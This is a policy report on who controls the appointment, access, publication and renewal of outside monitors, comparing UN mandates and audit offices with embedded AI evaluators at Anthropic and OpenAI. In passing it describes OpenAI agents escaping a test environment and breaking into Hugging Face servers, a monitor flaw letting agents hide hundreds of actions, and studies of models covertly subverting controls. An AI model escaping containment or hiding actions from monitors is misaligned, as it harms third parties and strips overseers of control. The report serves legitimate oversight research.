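# Independence and mandate renewal of third-party AI verification and monitoring bodies

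## What a monitoring mandate is and how it can end

Third-party monitoring means an outside body checks what an organisation does, so the public does not have to rely on the organisation's own account. Accountants examine companies' books, inspectors visit missile sites under arms treaties, supervisors work inside banks, and since 2023 a few small groups have tested advanced AI models for the companies that build them. This report calls the company or state being checked the audited party and the outside body the monitor, even where its own field uses auditor, evaluator, inspector or examiner.

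A monitor's mandate is the statute, treaty, resolution or contract that sets its task, term, access and right to report. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) defines a mandate more narrowly, as a request or directive for action in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of an intergovernmental body. A private contract between an AI company and an evaluator would not count under that definition, though it serves the same purpose.

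*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training, while evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The paper defines an audit of a leading AI developer as one that does both and draws on non-public information. Because the audited party holds that information, the monitor needs either that party's cooperation or somebody who can compel it.

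### Six powers over a monitor

A monitor's independence depends on who can appoint it, pay it, grant it access, control what it publishes, renew its mandate and dismiss it. Different people can hold these powers, and an audited party that keeps only one of them may still have considerable influence over the monitor.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, choose their own evaluators, which experts regard as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The audited party often also pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale runs from self-review, to a separate organisation paid by the audited party, to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays and that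 has enforceable access rights. Most third-party audits of algorithms today fall in the middle grade. One alternative is pooled funding, in which several companies pay into a common fund and an independent body pays the monitors from it.

A monitor that takes no fee can still receive other benefits that it could lose. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts no compensation for its evaluations. But METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that such benefits give it a reason to keep relations with the companies cordial.

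Access can range from typing questions into a finished product to reading internal records and interviewing staff. Control over publication also varies. A developer may require its approval before anything is published, or it may hold only a redaction right, which lets it have specified information removed. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but restrictions based on it are hard to keep narrow because the same technical detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

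A monitoring mandate can end when the monitor is dismissed or when its term expires without renewal. Dismissal is a deliberate act in the middle of a term, and whoever does it can expect questions. A company that would never dare to fire its evaluator can still let the contract run out without explaining why. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reduces the test of independence to "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". That is a good short test, but a fixed-term contract can protect a monitor from being fired, and so pass the first half, while leaving it exposed to non-renewal.

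Government audit offices have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in AI, because they examine ministries that may control their budgets. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, from their international association, INTOSAI, treats the powers of a supreme audit institution (SAI) separately. Its principles cover security of tenure, a broad mandate, unrestricted access to information, and the freedom to decide what to publish and when. It also calls for legislation on the appointment, reappointment and removal of an office's head, so that renewal does not depend on goodwill.

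### Five ways in which scrutiny ends

A party that wants a monitor gone has several routes:

- It can dismiss the monitor. In some Commonwealth countries the head of the national audit office has little security of tenure and may lose the post without proper process, according to *Making SAI independence a reality*.
- It can refuse renewal, as Russia did in 2024 when it vetoed a new term for the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.
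- It can withdraw access, or fail to grant it again. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and then seems to have had no special access up to the time of AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.
- It can cut off money or staff. Some Commonwealth audit offices depend for their budgets on the government they audit, and cannot hire or promote their own people.
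- It can put a weaker body in the monitor's place. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the regulator had let the manufacturer check its own aircraft.

Outsiders can see when a monitor is dismissed or not renewed, because there is a date and usually a document. A mandate that ends through lack of money or access is harder to spot, because the monitor may keep it for years while checking less and less. UN member states have created many mandates without the money to carry them out. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025) reports that over 15% of the General Assembly's new mandates in 2024 came with no new funding, and that the number of such mandates has quadrupled since 2000.

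Cutting an evaluator's time can also weaken a mandate without anyone cancelling it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model called Astra before release. It narrowed the scope of its assessment and then got four days, NPR reported. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more.

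### Lapse by default and continuation by default

Every mandate needs a rule for what happens when nobody can agree on whether to renew it. The mandate can lapse by default, meaning it ends unless someone renews it, or continue by default, meaning it goes on until someone ends it. A provision that makes a mandate lapse by default is called a sunset clause.

The UN Security Council's voting rules show why it matters whether a mandate expires unless renewed or continues until ended. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour from the fifteen members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). An abstention by a permanent member does not block it. If fourteen members want to keep a monitor and one permanent member wants it gone, that member can end the mandate by vetoing its renewal, but it cannot end a mandate that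 continues by default, because that would take nine votes.

| Rule in the mandate | Motion | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse by default | Extend the monitor's term | 14 | 1 (permanent member) | Motion fails; the monitor goes |
| Continuation by default | End the monitor's mandate | 1 (permanent member) | 14 | Motion fails; the monitor stays |

The members' views are identical in both rows and both motions fail. All that differs is what a failed motion leaves in place.

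The default matters even without the veto, though the veto makes it matter more. If no member had a veto but motions still needed nine votes, eight members might favour the monitor while seven opposed it. A motion to extend the mandate would then fail with eight votes, and the monitor would end if the default were lapse. A motion to end the mandate would also fail, with seven votes, so the monitor would survive if the default were continuation. In general, without vetoes, the monitor needs nine supporters under lapse but only seven under continuation, because seven are enough to keep the other side below nine. With vetoes, every permanent member must at least tolerate the monitor under lapse, while a single permanent member can save it under continuation.

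*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) uses the legal scholar David Caron's term "reverse veto" for the power to block the end of a measure. After the first Gulf War, the United States held a reverse veto over the sanctions on Iraq, so other Council members could not ease them while it objected. The paper also describes a middle course, the trigger termination, in which the Council authorises another actor to end a measure early. Drafters have to settle who can activate the trigger, on what grounds, and how long the measure then takes to end. Requiring a large majority protects a monitor much better than letting any single state activate the trigger on its own belief, which is close to giving each state an ordinary veto that never expires.

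UN mandates usually continue by default. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (31 March 2026) reaffirmed that mandates stay valid until they are fully implemented or expire on their own terms, unless member states decide otherwise. By the UN's count, more than 85 per cent of active mandates contain no instructions on review or termination. In the same resolution, the Assembly agreed to include review clauses in all new and renewed mandates. A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because the mandate continues if members review it and cannot agree.

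UN officials have noticed that members tend to renew mandates out of habit, even when a real decision is due. A monitor whose mandate lapses unless renewed may therefore look permanent for a decade, until one member with a veto blocks renewal.

Outside the UN, whether a mandate continues or lapses by default depends mostly on its form. A statute normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it. A fixed-term contract lapses at the end of its term, and a new one needs both parties' signatures, so an audited party that signed the contract can veto renewal even if no clause gives it that right.

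### What a legislature can do to a company and nobody can do to most states

A legislature can order a company under its jurisdiction to admit a monitor, whether or not the company agrees. It can also decide who appoints and pays the monitor, and punish refusal. Bank supervision works this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a supervisor who sits inside the bank, is paid by the state or from a levy, and can escalate from a letter to the loss of the bank's licence. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its own member banks when rumours spread, published what it found and expelled those that failed. Legislators later turned this private supervision into law. Supervisors do not always use their legal powers, however. The Swiss supervisor FINMA had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank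 collapsed in 2023.

States have no legislature above them, and international law generally binds a state only to what it has accepted. Foreign or international monitors therefore need host consent, which is the state's agreement to let them work on its territory. The state may give that consent in a treaty or by invitation, often on terms that let it withdraw.

The main exception is a binding decision of the Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to international peace. Farrall and Halliday note in *Transnational Legal Order through Rule of Law?* that the Council's decisions bind every UN member, whether or not it consents. But a permanent member can veto a Chapter VII measure aimed at itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement. Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation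 that follows the Council, expects the veto to survive in its current form because all five permanent members would have to support any change. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, both hold vetoes, so neither can be forced to accept inspections by this route.

Even a state without a veto can refuse to let inspectors in. A company that locks out a lawful inspector will face a court and, if necessary, the police, but when a state does so, the response depends on how much other governments are willing to do.

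### Why anyone wants a mandate to expire

Given all this, a sunset clause can look like a gift to the audited party. There are respectable reasons for having one.

Monitors and other bodies with delegated powers make mistakes and overreach, and an expiry date provides a regular occasion to correct them. The UN Security Council's sanctions on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, which began in 1999, came to cover people who had too little chance to contest their listing, and the Council took years to change the procedure. Galbraith points out that people who hope for renewal tend to listen to those who will vote on it.

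Circumstances also change, and a monitor with no end date may stay in place however well the monitored party behaves. China raised a similar objection to sanctions at a Security Council meeting on Sudan in March 2023. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023), it accused some Council members of perpetuating sanctions through benchmarks too high for the country ever to meet.

An expiry date can also make intrusive monitoring acceptable. A monitor reads trade secrets or walks through military sites, and an audited party that would refuse this permanently may agree to it for two years. Galbraith makes the same argument about ambivalent Council members, who find it easier to let a measure pass when they know it will end without another vote.

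A monitor is accountable to whoever controls its renewal. Its attentiveness to them is good if they are a neutral legislature, but worrying if they are the audited party or its ally. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* reports that Russia privately threatened to veto the 2023 renewal of sanctions on Al-Shabaab, the Islamist insurgency in Somalia, unless Britain agreed to delete part of the text. The renewal date gave Russia something to bargain with. In a joint submission of February 2026, the International Service for Human Rights and other nongovernmental organisations opposed standard sunset clauses for human rights mandates, arguing that victims' needs and assessments should be paramount in any decision to end one (ISHR, 2026).

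### How AI evaluation began

Outside evaluation of advanced AI started with private arrangements that left almost all of the six powers with the developers. In early 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later insisted that nobody should describe this work as an audit. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. Its staff could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen tasks) and never saw the final version. The companies gave METR free computing credits for its research.

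Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers still usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) surveys work reporting that researchers who probe models without such a contract risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some have called for a legal safe harbour to protect these researchers.

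The evaluators are small organisations, and by one estimate there are only a few dozen worldwide. They often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR in September 2026 that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Terms have improved in places without such a law. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR thanked the companies' staff for working out a process without an established template. By October, Anthropic had gone further by taking in METR staff as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access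 as employees.

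## METR's team inside Anthropic

METR was already one of Anthropic's more demanding reviewers before it had a team inside the company. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In May METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and development (R&D), the use of AI to build better AI, and did not think the evidence supported the conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. Five months later Anthropic let a METR team work in its offices.

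### From the pledge to the terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also called on each leading company to give embedded evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, without waiting for its rivals, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. The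 quoted passage does not specify who could withdraw the access, or how long it would last beyond "ongoing".

On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes the four layers of control that each company agreed it should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
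2. An internal team that tests those controls and checks that staff fix the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls for itself.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of both and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no penalties and no federal agency supervising it. It has no rules on who counts as independent, what the evaluator must test, or whether anyone has to publish the results. A company could satisfy the third layer with an evaluator that it chose, paid and could dismiss at will. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

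The first draft contract contradicted the promise of no editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened. Anthropic partly disputed this account, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved approval rights only over reports by new firms.

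METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a proposal to developers published on 14 October, names three subjects that an outside assessor should examine: a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse ones; whether the AI agents a developer uses internally could do serious harm without being caught; and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Reuters reported that METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Reuters' summary of these conditions does not include a minimum term or notice before access ends.

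### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced the arrangement the next day. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

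METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR can then publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and dispute the decision, as long as it does not reveal the material itself.

Press accounts differ on the restrictions covering customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (a model's internal design). Reuters reported that all three remain off limits to METR. A shorter Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead describes them as grounds for redaction and includes only certain details of the architecture. UA.News also describes them as grounds for redaction. If Anthropic can only redact the architecture, METR can read it, judge whether it bears on its findings,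 and warn the public that part of the evidence is missing. METR cannot make that judgment if the architecture is off limits.

METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio and others |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | No evaluator announced in these reports |
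| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, and Anthropic has said it will consider wider access and publication rights for SecureBio afterwards. Because Anthropic will decide whether to grant these after reading the review, SecureBio has a motive to write a lenient one, though there are good reasons to start a new evaluator with limited access.

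Of the six powers over a monitor, METR has clearly gained control over most of what it publishes. It also takes no pay from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and still grants its access. It is much less clear who controls renewal and dismissal.

### Who pays METR, and who pays Accenture

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. In the six months to mid-August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, so it could still pay salaries if it fell out with Anthropic.

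Free tokens are the exception, and METR describes the amount as significant. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and estimates that METR's are worth millions of dollars. He adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which had received money from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

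An accounting firm with ties like these might have to turn the job down. But METR's published reviews show little sign of deference, and after its May review, a developer that wanted a compliant evaluator would have had reason to look elsewhere. METR is more vulnerable to pressure over access to unreleased models, which foundation funding cannot buy.

Accenture, the consulting firm, works for Anthropic on different terms. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly, and that the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from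 pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put $1 billion or more into AI safety by 2031, but those figures do not show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Anthropic.

The lack of a pool explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator, but not why it chose Accenture, a firm with which it does so much other business. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, while METR does unless free tokens count as business.

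Formal standards offer less help. METR contributed to AEF-1, a standard for evaluation methodology, according to METR's *Careers*. But Stanciuc found in September that no standard yet covered what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so Anthropic and METR had to negotiate those points.

### What METR has published since

METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes three reviews of Anthropic published after the announcement, but none came from the embedded arrangement.

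The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, because METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced the new access. Under the older terms, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company commented. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

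The other two came out on 5 November and drew on much better access. For about 11 weeks METR examined internal data on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, including test scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

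METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration.

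Anthropic let METR publish these findings even though it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. But the company could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to METR's account of the process, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and in a few cases Anthropic had also declined to share relevant data that it considered too sensitive.

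Readers therefore got METR's verdict without most of the grounds for it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant's signature is useful without the working papers because other accountants would apply much the same rules. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge the verdict.

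The embedded team's redaction terms look much better than these. Much of what Anthropic cut in November concerned the causes of its faster progress, which is neither customer data nor legally privileged. Some of it might count as architecture, and the press accounts may not list every category. But Anthropic still has the same reasons for secrecy, so METR should expect disputes over what each category covers.

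### The case for limits

Anthropic has more than one reason to withhold information. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, a reasonable fear when evaluators work for several developers. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI in November, though thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers its terms short of employee-level access.

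The negotiators discussed two precautions: having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and requiring evaluators to stay away from other developers while embedded at one. The first would be hard to combine with the private staff interviews that METR wants, since employees are unlikely to voice complaints while a colleague is watching. The second is easier to defend but would burden METR, which has told the press it employs about 35 people. Reuters does not report whether the final terms included either precaution.

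Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. To protect what developers share, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename.

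McCandlish also defended the November redactions by arguing that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would hurt the company commercially. He wrote that it would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is serious, but it applies to some of the most important evidence about the pace of AI development, and Anthropic also profits from the secrecy. Giving the full report to a government body bound to confidentiality would address the concern about rivals without leaving Anthropic as the only judge of what to withhold.

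The exclusion of customer data is the easiest to justify, because customers did not agree to let METR read their conversations. But METR might need some of that data to investigate an incident involving a customer.

### Who can end the arrangement

Neither Reuters nor UA.News reports a term for the arrangement, a notice period, or any rule on who may end it. They also don't say what METR could publish if its access stopped. Their accounts therefore don't show whether the mandate lapses or continues by default.

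The default may matter less in practice here than it does for a UN monitor. METR's team works on Anthropic's laptops, in Anthropic's offices and through accounts that Anthropic controls, so the company could shut the team out in an afternoon, regardless of the contract. A notice clause might give METR grounds to complain or sue, but it would not restore access that day.

Gyges raises the same objection, though he ranks it last among his complaints. He argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know they can lose their place if they do not "play nice". He would have preferred a legal agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

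Anthropic has a strong reason not to expel METR. It publicized the arrangement, compared it with bank supervision, and signed an accord that calls for external evaluation. If it expelled METR after a critical report, customers, investors and legislators would probably assume that the evaluators had found something worse. There is also some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, since it widened METR's access a few months after the hostile review in May.

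That reply applies much better to a sudden expulsion than to a slow decline, in which Anthropic keeps the team but leaves it out of new projects or reads the redaction categories more broadly each year. The team could also become too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warned that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the internal documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

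A public exit also works as a threat only if METR can explain why it left. According to Reuters, some contracts between developers and evaluators bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator under such a contract could announce its departure but might have to leave out the reason. The threat would be much stronger if METR had the right to publish a final statement after its access ends, covering unfinished inquiries and refused requests.

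METR would have its own reasons to hesitate before leaving, because it would lose the access to Anthropic's work that it had spent years seeking. Its departure also wouldn't leave Anthropic without an outside evaluator to cite under the White House accord, since Accenture would remain, paid by Anthropic.

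## OpenAI's fixed-term agreements with four evaluators

On 12 September 2026, the same day Amodei made Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. He had good reason to, because in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups that study AI safety: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company called the agreements a first phase and counted them towards its commitments under the White House accord.

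### What each group agreed to

| Evaluator | Team and length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact |
| METR | Not reported | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Six weeks, team size not reported | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Findings, after redaction, but nothing on internal-only models |
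| Goodfire | Not reported | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI will supply the relevant code, datasets and records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. Apollo can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty,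 security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. Apollo may find it hard to tell why material was withheld, since it will not have seen it.

METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, as long as they concern one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour.

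Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can use some unreleased models, but the public will not see its results for OpenAI's internal models. This is a serious gap because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. It will use its own software to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire is a weak monitor of OpenAI because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

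None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

### When the term runs out

Apollo's mandate ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to a further arrangement. OpenAI could therefore let either mandate lapse, even if it found the pilot useful.

OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models, examine the tests in more depth, and include information on how the results affect decisions to release a model. That information is probably the most important thing Transluce could look at, but OpenAI has not yet committed to the second assessment. Like SecureBio at Anthropic, Transluce will be hoping for more access while it writes its first review, which puts it in much the same position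 as a company auditor who wants to keep a client.

Limits on scope can constrain a monitor just as limits on time can. OpenAI has "preliminarily agreed" to a second METR assessment, of the systems it uses to monitor its agents, and says it intends this one to be broader than the last. But the assessment is still "pending mutual agreement" on scope. If METR asks for all of the monitoring systems and OpenAI offers half, good-faith negotiations can delay the assessment for months without OpenAI ever refusing it. METR could accept the half or complain in public, but a small evaluator that wants to work with the company again will usually accept.

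The delay matters because METR has already found problems in OpenAI's monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. They could do so in a second assessment.

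Short agreements also have advantages, and not only for OpenAI. Neither side has much experience of this work, and a pilot lets them find out what goes wrong before they commit to years of it. Terms can also improve from one engagement to the next, as METR's did at OpenAI over the summer:

- In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol.
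- For the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.
- For the Hugging Face investigation, METR could describe the terms of its engagement and signal whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

Apollo's November terms go a little further, because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. An evaluator that had signed a three-year contract in June might still need the communications team's approval. But each of these improvements needed OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI could offer worse terms next time.

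### The attestation rule

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about what its team learns from talking to staff. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI chooses the employees with whom Apollo may speak. Apollo can suggest others.
2. If an employee who is not on the list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.
3. Apollo cannot publish information just because an employee mentioned it. It must either establish the point independently or obtain a formal attestation, in which OpenAI vouches for the information.
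4. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so in its report and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It still cannot publish the information.

If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for part of a training run, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report any it finds without an attestation, subject to redaction. If the records fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, readers would learn that the company had declined to confirm something relevant to one of the four claims, but not that the monitor was off.

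A rule like this makes sense because employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark. Apollo's right to report a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI to confirm what is true, but how much depends on how specific Apollo can be. "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring during training" would prompt questions, while "OpenAI declined one attestation" would get little attention.

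The rule can also expose employees. When Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and because the list of approved staff is short, it may quickly work out who. Employees had particular reason to worry about this after early October.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI found the three had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures.

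The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

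OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. It said its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

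The three may have broken a sensible rule, or one that nobody enforced until their views became inconvenient, and outsiders cannot determine which. Privacy is an ordinary reason for an employer to stay silent, but OpenAI's silence also prevents anyone from checking its account. Korbak and Balesni have only their own word as evidence of what the company told them, but their stories are similar, and OpenAI has not publicly said that their contacts with evaluators were irrelevant.

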